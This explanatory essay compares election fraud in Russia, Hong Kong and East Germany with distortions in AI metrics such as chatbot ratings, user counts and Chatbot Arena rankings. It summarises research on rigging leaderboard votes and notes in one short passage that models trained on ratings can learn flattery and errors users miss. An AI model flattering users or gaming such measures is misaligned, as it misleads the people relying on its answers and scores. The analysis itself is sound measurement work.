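Candidate filtering means keeping unwanted candidates or parties off the ballot. The political scientist David Szakonyi, who studied it in Russian mayoral elections, treats it as a strategic choice. An official who disqualifies a strong challenger over paperwork doesn't have to invent votes later.

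In the five years before the 2026 election, the number of party lists fell by 27 percent and the number of district candidates by 25 percent, according to Russian Election Monitor. Officials at first allowed Yabloko, the openly anti-war party, to run. It had won 1.34 percent in 2021, and its 40-word manifesto called for peace, a ceasefire and a life without fear. Public interest then surged, and on 10 August the Supreme Court removed its list. A week later a court sentenced the party's deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison. Ten parties remained, according to Meduza's *Russia held its first State Duma election since the full-scale invasion* (2026).

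FIIA reports that, by pollsters' highest estimate, Yabloko could have won 24 percent, though enthusiasm for a party that has just become newsworthy often fades. The formal grounds for the ban included campaign finance and alleged copyright infringement, but FIIA's researchers think the authorities mainly wanted to prevent an election from showing how many people opposed the war. They see the same fear in the removal of Nikolai Bondarenko, a Communist politician and video blogger whose party was loyal but who had his own audience.

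How a ban changes the result depends on what the banned party's supporters do next. Suppose that without the ban, 1,000 of a district's 2,000 voters would have voted, 450 for the ruling party, 150 for the banned anti-war party and 400 for others. Russia calculates a party's share by dividing its votes by all ballots cast, including spoiled ones.

| The 150 anti-war voters | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
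|---|---|---|
| Vote for their own party | 50% | 45% |
| Stay at home | 42.5% | 53% |
| Switch to another permitted party | 50% | 45% |
| Spoil their ballots | 50% | 45% |

So the ban improves the ruling party's share only if opponents stop voting, which lowers turnout. This may be part of why the Kremlin needed so much pressure from employers to get people to the polls in the same campaign.

### Hong Kong's higher turnout from fewer votes

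Hong Kong has had the same difficulty. Beijing rewrote the city's election rules in 2021 so that only "patriots" could stand for its legislature, and turnout fell from 58.28 percent in 2016 to 30.2 percent that year. The change eliminated the opposition, according to The Independent's *Hong Kong voters’ turnout ticks up amid public anger over deadly fire*. In December 2025, turnout rose slightly. These are the provisional counts for the directly elected seats, from the Hong Kong government's *Legislative Council General Election provisional voter turnout* for 2021 and the Hong Kong government's release of the same name for 2025:

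| | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 4,472,863 | 4,131,298 | −341,565 |
| Votes | 1,350,680 | 1,317,682 | −32,998 |
| Turnout | 30.2% | 31.9% | +1.7 points |

Turnout in Hong Kong's Legislative Council election rose from a record low in 2021 to 31.9 percent in 2025, even though fewer people voted, because the electoral roll shrank faster than the number of votes. With the 2021 roll, the votes cast in 2025 would have produced turnout of 29.5 percent, a new low. The Star's *Hong Kong Legco election’s 31.9% turnout surpasses record low of 2021* (2025) reported both the higher rate and the lower number of votes, but a reader who saw only the rate would have thought that participation had recovered.

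This doesn't mean that officials cut the roll to improve the figure. The city's Electoral Affairs Commission (EAC) says staff check the register every year by following up undelivered election mail, comparing addresses with other departments' records and looking for voters registered in demolished buildings. If they suspect that someone has moved, they send an inquiry. In 2025, about 71,100 people were due to lose their registration because they hadn't answered, and about 2,900 replied in time to stay on. The other 68,200 or so outnumbered the year's 36,591 new voters by almost two to one.

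Many of those people may have emigrated or moved, in which case removing them made the roll more accurate. The 2021 turnout figure would then have been a little too low, because the roll still included people who no longer lived there. Others may have ignored an official letter, as people uninterested in elections tend to. Either way, shortening the roll raised the turnout percentage without any additional votes.

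These voters choose only 20 of the legislature's 90 members. Business and professional groups choose 30, and an Election Committee chooses 40, according to Shao (2025), in *HK LegCo sees 40 new faces elected following 31.9% turnout*. In the 2025 election, 1,458 of the committee's 1,466 members voted, or 99.45 percent. All 71 voters in the technology group took part, as did all 307 in one of the commercial groups. In the education group, which has almost 75,000 voters, turnout was 36 percent.

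In November 2026, Hong Kong elected much of a new Election Committee. Turnout was 98.79 percent, with 5,640 people voting, according to Global Times' *Hong Kong Election Committee Subsector Ordinary Elections successfully held* (2026). Xinhua's *Hong Kong announces results of 2026 Election Committee subsector elections* (2026) reported that 856 candidates competed for 723 seats and another 259 won without a contest. The new committee will choose the city's leader and help decide who may stand for the legislature. An electorate this small, made up largely of people with a stake in the system, can produce a very high turnout without fraud or threats.

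It has also become harder to see who is missing. In the 2021 election, turnout was 7 percent among voters aged 30 and under and 46 percent among those over 60, while in 2016 it had been above 50 percent in every age group. The blog post *A cunning solution to low voter turnout* (biglychee, 2026) quotes these figures from the South China Morning Post. Election officials have since stopped compiling turnout by age and sex, citing a lack of operational need, according to *Concerns raised as Hong Kong stops compiling voter turnout data* (Cheng, 2026). The new rules weren't the only thing that changed after 2016, so they may not explain the whole drop. But without the breakdown by age, nobody can tell whether young people have started voting again.

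### Users who don't rate, and users who leave

A chatbot's approval score leaves people out too. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and half of them are pleased with it. Two percent of the pleased users leave a rating, and so do 1 percent of the displeased. That gives 100 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so measured approval is 67 percent. In general,

approval = (pleased users × their rating rate) ÷ (all users who rate)

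Now suppose half of the displeased users quit. The 100 thumbs-up remain, but the thumbs-down fall to 25. Approval rises to 80 percent, even though the company has lost a quarter of its users and has not won anyone over.

The first of these errors could raise or lower measured approval, because angry people may be more likely to rate than contented ones. If the rating rates in the example were reversed, measured approval would start at 33 percent, well below the truth. But the departure of unhappy users would still raise it to 50 percent. Losing users improves the score as long as the people who leave are less happy than those who stay and nobody's rating habits change.

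Companies rarely publish the share of answers that users rate, so the 1 and 2 percent are only assumptions. Online shopping provides better evidence. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied eBay, where more than 99 percent of the average seller's ratings were positive. Many buyers left no rating, so the economists calculated positive ratings as a share of all sales, which lowered the average to roughly two-thirds. Some silent buyers were surely content, but this measure helped predict whether a seller's customers would return to the site, so some of the silence reflected disappointment.

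The voters on Chatbot Arena are also a self-selected group. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who ran the site, expected them to be mainly AI hobbyists and researchers (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Their preferences may differ from those of, say, a pensioner asking about a gas bill.

Missing ratings matter less when a company compares two models than when it reports how many people like one. If it assigns users to the models at random and both groups have similar rating habits, the missing ratings bias both scores in much the same way. The comparison becomes unreliable when one model makes people more likely to give a rating or drives away more unhappy users. A company can check for this by following everyone who started in the same week and counting those who left.

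The Soviet certificates are the closest electoral match to unhappy users leaving an AI system, because discontented voters often removed themselves from the figure. But Soviet officials struck the names off and knew what was happening, while unhappy users can leave without anyone at an AI company doing anything. The resulting inflated approval is misleading but not manufactured, because the test requires someone with power to have caused the distortion.

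That would change if a company asked for ratings only after conversations that went well, or made the thumbs-down button hard to find. Retailers have done similar things. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had kept reviews of fewer than four stars off its website. There is no comparable case about chatbot ratings.

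### Who counts as an active user

Companies have more direct control over user numbers, because they decide what counts as use. In July 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company's Copilot apps had more than 100 million monthly users, and that more than 800 million people a month used AI features across all its products. The larger number includes people who came for another product and used an AI feature inside it.

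Google reported an even wider gap that month. Its Gemini chatbot app had more than 450 million monthly users, while AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above some search results, had more than two billion. People have to open Gemini to use it, but they can encounter an AI Overview while looking up a train time, and Google offers no setting that turns the summaries off altogether.

Even a careful count of people who chose to use a chatbot can include some of them twice. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) note in *How People Use ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's user totals count accounts, so someone with two accounts appears as two users. For people who don't log in, the count relies on browser cookies, so a returning visitor who has cleared them can be counted as a new user.

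Unlike double counting, which is an ordinary measurement error, adding AI to a popular product is a deliberate decision, and the company gains from the larger user count. This is more like enlarging the electorate than stuffing a ballot box, because the added users are real people. But users of a search engine are free to leave, and nobody intimidates them into reading the summary. Google has also said that people search more for the kinds of questions where AI Overviews appear, which suggests that many find them useful.

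Microsoft and Google told investors which products their larger figures covered. The figures are misleading when people cite them as the number of users who have chosen AI. To estimate how many have, a company could switch the feature off for a random group of users and count how many turn it back on. The difference in use between that group and users whose feature was left on would show how much of the use came from the default.

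### Which models reach the leaderboard

The concern with Chatbot Arena's ranking is closer to candidate filtering, because companies can try out models there before deciding which to release. The best-known dispute began in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a score that would have put its Maverick model second, but voters had given that score to an "experimental" version that was tuned for conversation and hadn't been released to the public. When the site tested the version people could download, it came 32nd.

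Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the Llama 4 launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one benefits from luck as well as quality, because scores based on a limited number of votes vary by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

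Suppose chance typically moves a score by 10 points. If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. A model gets a 20-point lead over an equally good opponent by winning about 53 percent of the votes between them. That lead can move it up several places when the leading models have similar scores.

The paper also objected to how the site divided its traffic. It estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of the arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7 percent combined. More data can help a company train models to suit the arena's voters. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking,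 so they had first-hand experience of the system and an interest in the outcome.

The site's operators replied that any company could submit models for private testing, and that submitting more models than other companies did was not unfair to them. They said they published the score of the model a company released, so the company couldn't simply pick its best result from testing. They also thought the paper's simulations exaggerated the advantage, and estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

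Part of this disagreement is about how to interpret the best score among 27 versions. If the versions are equally good, the winner's lead is luck and will shrink as new votes come in. If they differ in quality, the winner may deserve its score, and the operators are right that trying many designs and keeping the best is ordinary product development. But the score would still show only that the model suits the arena's voters, and a company that can test 27 versions has more chances to find a model that does.

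The rules that followed the dispute still allowed private testing, but only publicly available models could appear on the ranking. The operators also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. This deals with luck fairly well, because the company didn't choose the version based on those votes, but it does less about unequal access to data.

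Selective publication is the closest AI match for filtering so far, but Meta could filter only its own models. It chose which versions the public heard about and gained from a high ranking. It couldn't remove competitors, as Russian officials did when they struck off a rival party. Meta acted more like a party that secretly tests 27 candidates on voters and advertises only the most popular one. With Maverick, the advertised score didn't describe the model people could download.

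The site's quiet retirement of models would be closer to what happened to Yabloko if the operators had picked models to retire in order to protect a favourite. Singh and colleagues showed that downloadable models were put at a disadvantage, but not that anyone intended this. A site with limited traffic has to stop showing some models, and old or little-used ones are the obvious choice.

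## When are figures simply invented, and how can anyone tell?

Real visitors cast the votes that lifted Meta's experimental model, although Meta used those votes selectively. Election officials, by contrast, can invent figures by stuffing ballot boxes with ballots that no voter cast, crediting one party with another's votes, or ignoring the count and writing down a new one.

Nobody publishes a list of forged ballots, so researchers look for odd patterns in the results. Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) distinguishes an anomaly, which is a departure from how people normally vote, from falsification, which is a crime. A statistician can find an anomaly without knowing its cause, but proving falsification requires a court, and Russian courts don't accept statistical arguments.

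### Too many round numbers

People like round numbers, so an official who invents a result may pick one. Kobak and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012. They called a polling station "integer" if its turnout or the leader's share of the vote was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. They needed this margin because a station often can't hit a whole percentage exactly. With 974 registered voters, the closest it can get to 70 percent turnout is 682 voters, or 70.02 percent.

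Some honest stations will be integer by luck. The allowance covers a tenth of the distance between one whole number and the next, so turnout has a one-in-ten chance of qualifying, and so does the leader's share:

chance that at least one qualifies = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19 percent

This is only approximate, because small stations behave differently. At a station with exactly 100 voters, every possible turnout is a whole-number percentage. The researchers therefore left out stations with fewer than 100 voters, along with any that reported more than 99 percent, and simulated what chance would produce at the rest. They kept each station's real number of voters and gave every voter a chance of turning out equal to the station's reported turnout. A station with 1,000 voters and 60 percent turnout might come out at 58.7 percent in one run and 61.2 percent in the next. They simulated votes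 for the leader in the same way, ran each election 10,000 times and counted the integer stations in every run.

In 2000 and 2003, the actual number of integer stations was within the normal range. In every election from 2004 onwards, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 runs. The excess was around 1,000 of the country's roughly 95,000 polling stations, rising to almost 2,000 in 2008. Chance would typically move the number of integer stations by only about 120.

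The extra stations clustered at whole percentages above about 70, especially at multiples of five such as 75 and 80. More of them were just above a whole percentage than just below it, as if officials had been trying to reach it. The same kind of bunching occurred at 200 queries in the Chinese company.

Sloppy counting is the most obvious innocent explanation, since tired officials might round 683 ballots to 680. But the official forms contain only counts, and a round percentage usually requires a count that isn't round, like the 682 above. When Kobak and his colleagues dropped stations whose counts ended in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. They found no excess at half-percentages such as 72.5, which people don't find especially appealing. Simulating families and other groups of up to ten people who vote together didn't produce an excess at whole percentages. Elections in Spain, Germany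 and Poland had normal numbers of integer stations.

Turnout and the leader's share each had an excess when the researchers tested them separately. The separate tests matter because an organiser could reach exactly 80 percent turnout with real voters, by phoning people until the station got there and then stopping. An organiser could not do that with the leader's share, which nobody knows until officials open the boxes.

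Most of the excess came from 15 regions with about 30 percent of Russia's voters, and without them the peaks almost disappeared. Kobak and his colleagues suspect that regional officials encouraged or coordinated the fraud. The test can't estimate how many votes were false. It doesn't catch an official who invents a figure like 78.37 percent, so the 1,000 extra stations may be only those where officials were careless.

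### When turnout and the leader's share rise together

Ballot stuffing raises both turnout and the leader's share of the vote. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 registered voters at a polling station vote, half of them for the leader. The table shows how several kinds of interference would change these figures.

| After 400 people have voted | Ballots | For the leader | Turnout | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
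| Nobody interferes | 400 | 200 | 40% | 50% |
| Officials add 300 ballots for the leader | 700 | 500 | 70% | 71% |
| Employers bring 300 more people, who vote for the leader | 700 | 500 | 70% | 71% |
| Officials move 100 votes from other parties to the leader | 400 | 300 | 40% | 75% |

Analysts plot each polling station as a dot on a graph, with turnout along the bottom and the leader's share of the vote up the side. Stations with honest results form a cloud, while those with stuffed ballots trail away from it towards the top right, in what analysts call a comet's tail.

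Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist and one of the authors of the round-number study, uses this pattern to estimate the number of false votes. He assumes that in an honest election the ratio of the leader's votes to everyone else's doesn't depend on turnout. He takes that ratio from stations in the cloud and applies it to the rest:

suspicious votes = leader's votes − (everyone else's votes × honest ratio)

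In the second row of the table the honest ratio is 1, so the formula correctly gives 500 − 200 = 300. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov applied this approach to Russia's December 2011 parliamentary election in *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012). About 11 million of United Russia's 32.4 million votes looked suspicious, and without them its share would have fallen from 49 to about 39 percent.

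Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, simulated elections with two types of fraud. In "incremental" fraud, officials add some ballots for the winner and take some from opponents. In "extreme" fraud, they report almost complete turnout with nearly every vote for the winner. The researchers tried different amounts of each and kept the combination that best matched the real results. For Russia in 2011, the best match had incremental fraud in 64 percent of electoral units and extreme fraud in about 3 percent. For the March 2012 presidential election, the figures were 39 and 2 percent. Uganda's figures were also high, and those for nine other countries were zero or close to it.

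The 64 percent is the share of places with some fraud, not the share of votes that officials invented. The model also includes no explanation other than fraud for turnout and the winner's share rising together, so if they do so for another reason, it will probably count that as fraud.

### Could honest voters produce the same pattern?

Regional differences could make a leader do best where turnout is highest, even without cheating. This would happen if people in Russian villages voted more than people in cities and also liked the government more. When turnout is plotted against the winner's vote share, honest elections in other countries don't always form a single cluster. Canada's results formed two because Quebec votes differently from the rest of the country. Finland's spread out in two directions after controversy over a nationalist party, the True Finns, drew more people to the polls.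 Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences can affect their estimate of incremental fraud, but they don't accept that these differences could explain the roughly 3,000 Russian units where United Russia won every vote with almost complete turnout.

Kobak and colleagues checked whether turnout and United Russia's share of the vote in 2011 still rose together within smaller, more similar areas. The correlation was 0.68 across the whole country and 0.44 in cities alone, so differences between places seem to account for part of it. They don't account for all of it, because the two also rose together within 47 percent of constituencies, which are local groups of about 35 polling stations each.

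Moscow offers a better comparison because its people voted twice in three months. After allegations of fraud in December 2011 set off large protests, volunteers watched the presidential vote in March 2012 and most of the country's polling stations had live webcams. United Russia had done best at the Moscow stations with the highest turnout in December, but Putin did worst at those with the highest turnout in March. Their share of the vote typically varied by 12 points between stations in the same constituency in December and by 4 in March. It is hard to see why voting for a president instead of a party would make neighbouring stations so much more alike.

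About 5.5 percent of Russian polling stations had machines that scanned and counted the ballots. In 2011 United Russia's share was 7.1 percentage points lower at these stations than at others in the same constituencies. Officials may not have placed the machines at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

Treisman (2009), in *Elections in Russia, 1991-2008*, found that the Communists gained from high turnout in the first round of the 1996 presidential election, with a correlation of 0.41 across regions. In 1999 the correlation was also 0.41 for Fatherland–All Russia, a bloc that Moscow's mayor had formed with the presidents of Tatarstan and Bashkortostan. The Kremlin's party gained nothing from high turnout that year. After the bloc merged into United Russia and the governors aligned themselves with the Kremlin, the correlation for the Kremlin's party reached 0.90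 in 2007.

It seems much more likely that the regional bosses delivered the votes than that willing voters changed their minds each time the bosses changed sides. Genuine support for the Communists among rural pensioners could explain the 1996 result without pressure or fraud. Treisman accepts that innocent explanations are possible but considers pressure on voters, stuffed ballots and rewritten results more plausible.

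These replies still don't separate invented voters from frightened ones, because the second and third rows of the table have identical results. Kobak and his colleagues counted votes obtained under pressure among those that might be "unfair". The round-number test is more helpful. Across regions, turnout already correlated at 0.68 with the Kremlin party's vote in 2003, yet that year's results had no excess of round numbers. Officials may at first have mostly pressured real voters and begun inventing results in 2004, or they may have forged numbers more carefully before then.

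### How much of the 2026 turnout was real?

The mathematician Boris Ovchinnikov and the election observer Roman Udot put real turnout in Russia's September 2026 parliamentary election at about 40 percent, compared with the official figure of 59 percent. Meduza's *Actual turnout in Russia’s State Duma election was about 40%, experts say* (2026) gives their figure but no method. It is unclear whether their 40 percent includes people whose employers made them vote.

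Estimates of United Russia's real vote share are better documented. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, reports that IStories applied Shpilkin's method to results from the election commission's website when about 94 percent of the count was in. IStories excluded electronic votes in 32 regions and all votes in Moscow, where about 80 percent were electronic and the commission hadn't broken the results down by station. It took the honest ratio from stations with turnout of 20 to 29 percent, where United Russia's share did not yet rise with turnout. By this calculation, about 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes may have been false, and its real share was no more than 35 percent, compared with the official 58 percent.

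Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper in exile, arrived at 34 percent, according to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026). Since the newspaper used the same method on the same election as IStories, their agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right.

The IStories figure also allows a rough check on turnout. Official turnout was 59 percent of about 110 million registered voters, or about 65 million ballots. If 18.4 million of those were stuffed, 47 million people voted, and turnout was about 43 percent. *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) reports that analysts' estimates of false votes for United Russia range from 9 to 18 million. If 9 million were false, turnout was about 51 percent. So 40 percent is at the low end, but plausible if the higher estimates are right. Ovchinnikov also endorsed IStories' conclusion, so he may have arrived at his turnout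 figure in a similar way.

Re: Russia's *Two-stage Manipulation and The 'Deep Nation'* (2024) used the method to remove 22 million suspicious votes for Putin from the 2024 presidential count, and estimated real turnout at about 55 percent rather than the reported 77. Golos, a Russian election-monitoring group, called the 22 million a minimum because the method counts only stuffed ballots. Kobak and his colleagues had called their 11 million for 2011 a probable maximum because turnout and support can rise together naturally. Both cautions are reasonable, so the method can understate or overstate fraud.

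The method also needs many honest polling stations as a baseline, and these are becoming scarce. In 2021 most stations formed a cloud at around 35 to 40 percent turnout, with about 30 percent of the vote for United Russia. Meduza plotted 82,124 stations for 2026 and found that the cloud had become much smaller and the tail much denser. Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) reports that Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by Alexei Navalny, criticised the use of the method for this reason. If the remaining low-turnout stations are mostly in places where United Russia is unpopular, the honest ratio will be too low and the estimate of fraud too high.

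Instead of using the method, Ivan Shukshin, a former student of Shpilkin's, examined 73 changes to published results in Moscow and found that officials had moved votes from one party to another in every case. As the last row of the table shows, this makes the leader look popular without raising turnout. It can also make the estimate of fraud too low, because analysts may mistake a station where this happened for an honest one and use it to calculate the ratio.

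Some of the false votes went to A Just Russia, a small party that needed 5 percent to stay in parliament. According to Meduza, the fraud for United Russia was so extensive that it nearly pushed A Just Russia below that threshold. More than 60,000 votes for the smaller party then appeared in the official data within an hour. Shukshin thinks the Kremlin wanted to keep the political landscape unchanged, and that a huge win for United Russia was only part of this goal. If so, local officials had delivered more votes for United Russia than the Kremlin needed, and someone had to correct the result.

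### Checking the statistics against the ballots

Analysts rarely find out whether a suspicious result was false, but they did in Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow that elected a council over three days in September 2024. Officials sealed the first two days' ballots in numbered bags and left them in safes overnight. Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, compared photographs and videos of the bags and found signs of tampering at seven of the nine polling stations.

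They also studied the order in which officials had read out the ballots. Genuine ballots come out in a jumble, but false ones may still be in a stack. At one station, packs of identical ballots for the same five candidates interrupted a jumble that mostly favoured the opposition. There were 129 of these ballots, exactly as many as the first day's bag had held. If half of all voters choose a candidate, the chance that a particular 30 ballots in a row all include that candidate is

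0.5³⁰ ≈ 1 in a billion

Podlazov and Makarov calculated such chances for each station's longest runs. The statistics and the photographs agreed at eight stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, the statistics pointed to fraud and the photographs were inconclusive. One fraudulent station passed the original statistical tests and failed only a refined version, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Makarov, who sat on the town's election commission, had a personal stake in the dispute.

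Podlazov and Makarov think the 35 percent turnout was genuine, because somebody had replaced real ballots with false ones instead of adding more. Checking for excess turnout would not have revealed this fraud, which they estimate deprived the opposition of about half the council seats or more.

### Counting alongside the officials

Observers can also count the votes themselves. In the East German local elections of 7 May 1989, voters could only accept or reject a single official list of candidates. They accepted it by folding the ballot and putting it in the box, but had to cross out every name to reject it. The law allowed citizens to watch the count, so church and opposition groups sent people to polling stations in several cities to write down the number of No votes.

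That evening Egon Krenz, who headed the national election commission, announced that 98.85 percent had voted for the list. But observers at nearly every polling station in the Berlin district of Weissensee had counted roughly twice as many No votes as officials reported for the whole district. The government couldn't blame the difference on stations the observers had missed, because those could only have added more No votes. A partial count can therefore prove fraud if it finds more opposition votes than the official total.

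Courts heard cases about the fraud in East Germany and, after reunification, in Germany. Those convicted included Hans Modrow, who had run the ruling party in Dresden. The list had won easily even by the observers' figures. The observers also couldn't tell how many people had folded their ballots out of fear, since a parallel count checks only whether officials added up the votes correctly.

Observers can now photograph each station's tally sheet and compare it with the published result. In Moscow in 2026, election analyst Ivan Shukshin said that officials were rewriting tally sheets "on a large scale". According to Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026), an election commission member had to "fight" for the original sheet from polling station 2700, which gave United Russia 21.5 percent. Elsewhere, officials kept observers out, and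 some observers were beaten or detained. Observers can check even less when voting is electronic, because there is no count of paper ballots to watch.

### False votes on AI rankings

Someone who wants to promote an AI model could add false votes to a public ranking. Two papers from 2025 tested how many votes it would take to change a model's position on Chatbot Arena. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that about a thousand could be enough if the site had no defences. Min, Pang and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds could be enough. Both teams ran their tests offline, so they didn't affect the public ranking.

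Some of the site's operators worked on both the first paper and the defences. The site already had checks for automated visitors, limits on how fast people could vote and ways of spotting suspicious users. The operators planned to add logins and further checks that voters were human. These measures make cheating harder but not impossible.

The two papers show that false votes could distort a ranking, and AI companies clearly benefit from ranking high. Neither paper found that a company had cheated this way, so ballot stuffing does not yet meet the test for carrying over to AI rankings. In Russia, the officials who run the count are often the people who falsify it, whereas an outsider who adds votes to a ranking is more like a voter who votes twice. The site's operators have good reason to stop such outsiders, because their ranking is worth little if nobody trusts it.

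A company that collects its own thumbs-up ratings controls the count, but inventing ratings would spoil information it uses to improve its product, much as election fraud deprives a ruler of information about public opinion. It would have more reason to invent figures meant only for investors or buyers of the company. Charlie Javice sold a student-finance company called Frank to JPMorgan Chase in 2021 after claiming it had more than four million customers. Frank had fewer than 300,000, and a jury convicted her of fraud in 2025. AI companies also use customer numbers to attract money.

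### Which tests would work on AI scores?

Looking for bunching requires many separate figures, such as a chatbot's approval scores from 100 departments rather than one overall score. By chance, about ten of those scores would be within 0.05 points of a whole number, and even 16 would not be very surprising. Each department would need hundreds of ratings, because with only 20, every possible score is a multiple of five and so a whole number. The test also makes sense only where managers type in the figures, because nobody has a chance to round up a score that software calculates from clicks.

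Bunching is evidence that people were aiming at a number, but it doesn't prove that someone invented a figure. The staff who sent exactly 200 queries really sent them. An auditor would then have to look at what they did to reach that number.

Shpilkin's method has a closer equivalent. Take the earlier chatbot that got 15 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down for 1,000 answers, and suppose someone adds 30 false thumbs-up. Now 5 percent of answers have a rating instead of 2 percent, and approval is 90 percent instead of 75. With an honest ratio of three thumbs-up to one thumbs-down, the formula finds the false ratings:

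suspicious ratings = 45 − (5 × 3) = 30

An auditor could make this comparison across days, countries or versions of a product, but innocent explanations are even easier to find here than in elections. If a new version of the chatbot is much better, more users might be pleased enough to rate it, which would raise both figures without any fabrication. When only one answer in fifty gets a rating, a small change in who leaves one can change the approval rate a lot.

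The comparison between Russian stations with and without scanners suggests a better test. A site could require extra identity checks for a random half of its voters and see whether the two halves rank the models differently. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the Russian comparison. The checks might put off some honest voters, so the site would also need to track who stopped voting.

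A survey of randomly chosen users, including people who have never left a rating, can check ordinary approval scores much as a parallel count checks an election result. The margin of error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of replies, so 1,000 replies give an estimate within about three points. If thumbs-up ratings put approval at 90 percent and the survey finds 65, the ratings are misleading. The survey alone wouldn't show whether the gap came from false clicks or from disappointed users who left no rating, and people who ignore surveys may differ from those who answer them.

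Outsiders can do some of this checking without a company's help. A polling firm can ask a random sample of adults whether they used a particular chatbot last month and whether it was any good. Such a poll would be a fairly good check on claims of very large user numbers, but a poor one for a small product, because few people in the sample would have tried it. JPMorgan discovered the problem with Frank in a similar way, when it sent marketing emails to a sample of the supposed customers and most of the messages could not be delivered.

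The other tests need data that companies hold. For thumbs ratings, an auditor would need the number of answers, ratings and thumbs-up for each day, country and version. For a ranking, the auditor would need individual votes, the time of each vote, and codes that link each person's votes without naming the person. For use at work, the auditor would need each employee's total use per month. Companies could share these records with an auditor privately, since publishing them might expose individual users.

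Kobak and colleagues noted that it was unusual for Russia to publish detailed results from elections it was accused of falsifying. Chatbot Arena has released some of its votes, but a company that announces only an overall approval rate gives outsiders less to check than Russia's election commission did in 2011.

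## Can approval be sincere and still manufactured?

A survey of randomly chosen users can reveal false clicks and include people who never leave ratings, but it can't reveal when users like a bad answer only because they don't know it is bad. Elections have the same limitation. If a government hides its failures well enough, it may win by a landslide without intimidating or pressuring voters or forging votes.

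AI training can produce a similar result even if nobody intends to deceive. A model trained on people's ratings learns to give answers they like, which may include flattery and answers with mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Rulers who seem competent

Guriev and Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many modern dictators rule mainly by persuading people that they govern well. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, Alberto Fujimori's Peru, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Vladimir Putin's Russia.

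Their model has a ruler, a general public and a small "informed elite". The elite can tell whether the ruler is competent, but the public can't. Both groups want a competent ruler because living standards are higher on average under one, and the public will revolt if it decides that the ruler is incompetent. The elite can warn the public, so the ruler may censor the elite or buy its silence. The ruler can also broadcast propaganda that blames hard times on something else. Censorship, payoffs and propaganda all use up money that could have raised living standards.

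Citizens therefore have to judge from indirect signs. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) list three: how well people live, what the state tells them, and what the elite says through independent media. Someone who reasons sensibly from these signs can still reach the wrong conclusion.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose citizens start out thinking that their ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that nobody ever criticises a competent ruler. Let q be the chance that an incompetent ruler's failures go unreported. If citizens hear no criticism, then

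chance that the ruler is competent = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

If the press exposes 80 percent of bad rulers, its silence raises the chance that this one is competent from 50 to 83 percent. If citizens suspect that half of all bad rulers have silenced the press, they can expect it to expose only 40 percent of them, and its silence raises the chance to only 63 percent. If they know that the press can't report any failure, they learn nothing from its silence. A bad ruler who has silenced the press therefore gains most from citizens who still think it is free.

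This gives the ruler a reason to hide the censorship as well as the failures. In Singapore, Lee won over shareholders in the main media companies, and the newspapers' own boards censored them. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until its allies could take them over. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes. When an aide suggested threatening to kill one station owner, Montesinos instead stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, and the man lost his station under rules against foreign ownership of the media.

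*How Modern Dictators Survive*, an early version of Guriev and Treisman's theory, found that an incompetent ruler can last as long as economic shocks are not too large. The ruler's reputation may even improve while living standards fall. Guriev and Treisman expect informational autocracy mainly at middle levels of development, because silencing a very large educated elite costs too much, and where the elite is tiny, plain repression may be cheaper.

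### What the evidence shows

If rulers are replacing fear with persuasion, they should be killing and jailing fewer people. Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year under their rule, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent of leaders who started in the 1970s to 16 percent of those from the 2000s.

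These rulers also speak differently from old-style dictators. Guriev and Treisman counted words in speeches by seven such dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. Words about violence made up 1.41 percent of the dictators' speeches, 0.51 percent of the informational autocrats' and 0.65 percent of the democrats'. Lee's speeches resembled International Monetary Fund briefings.

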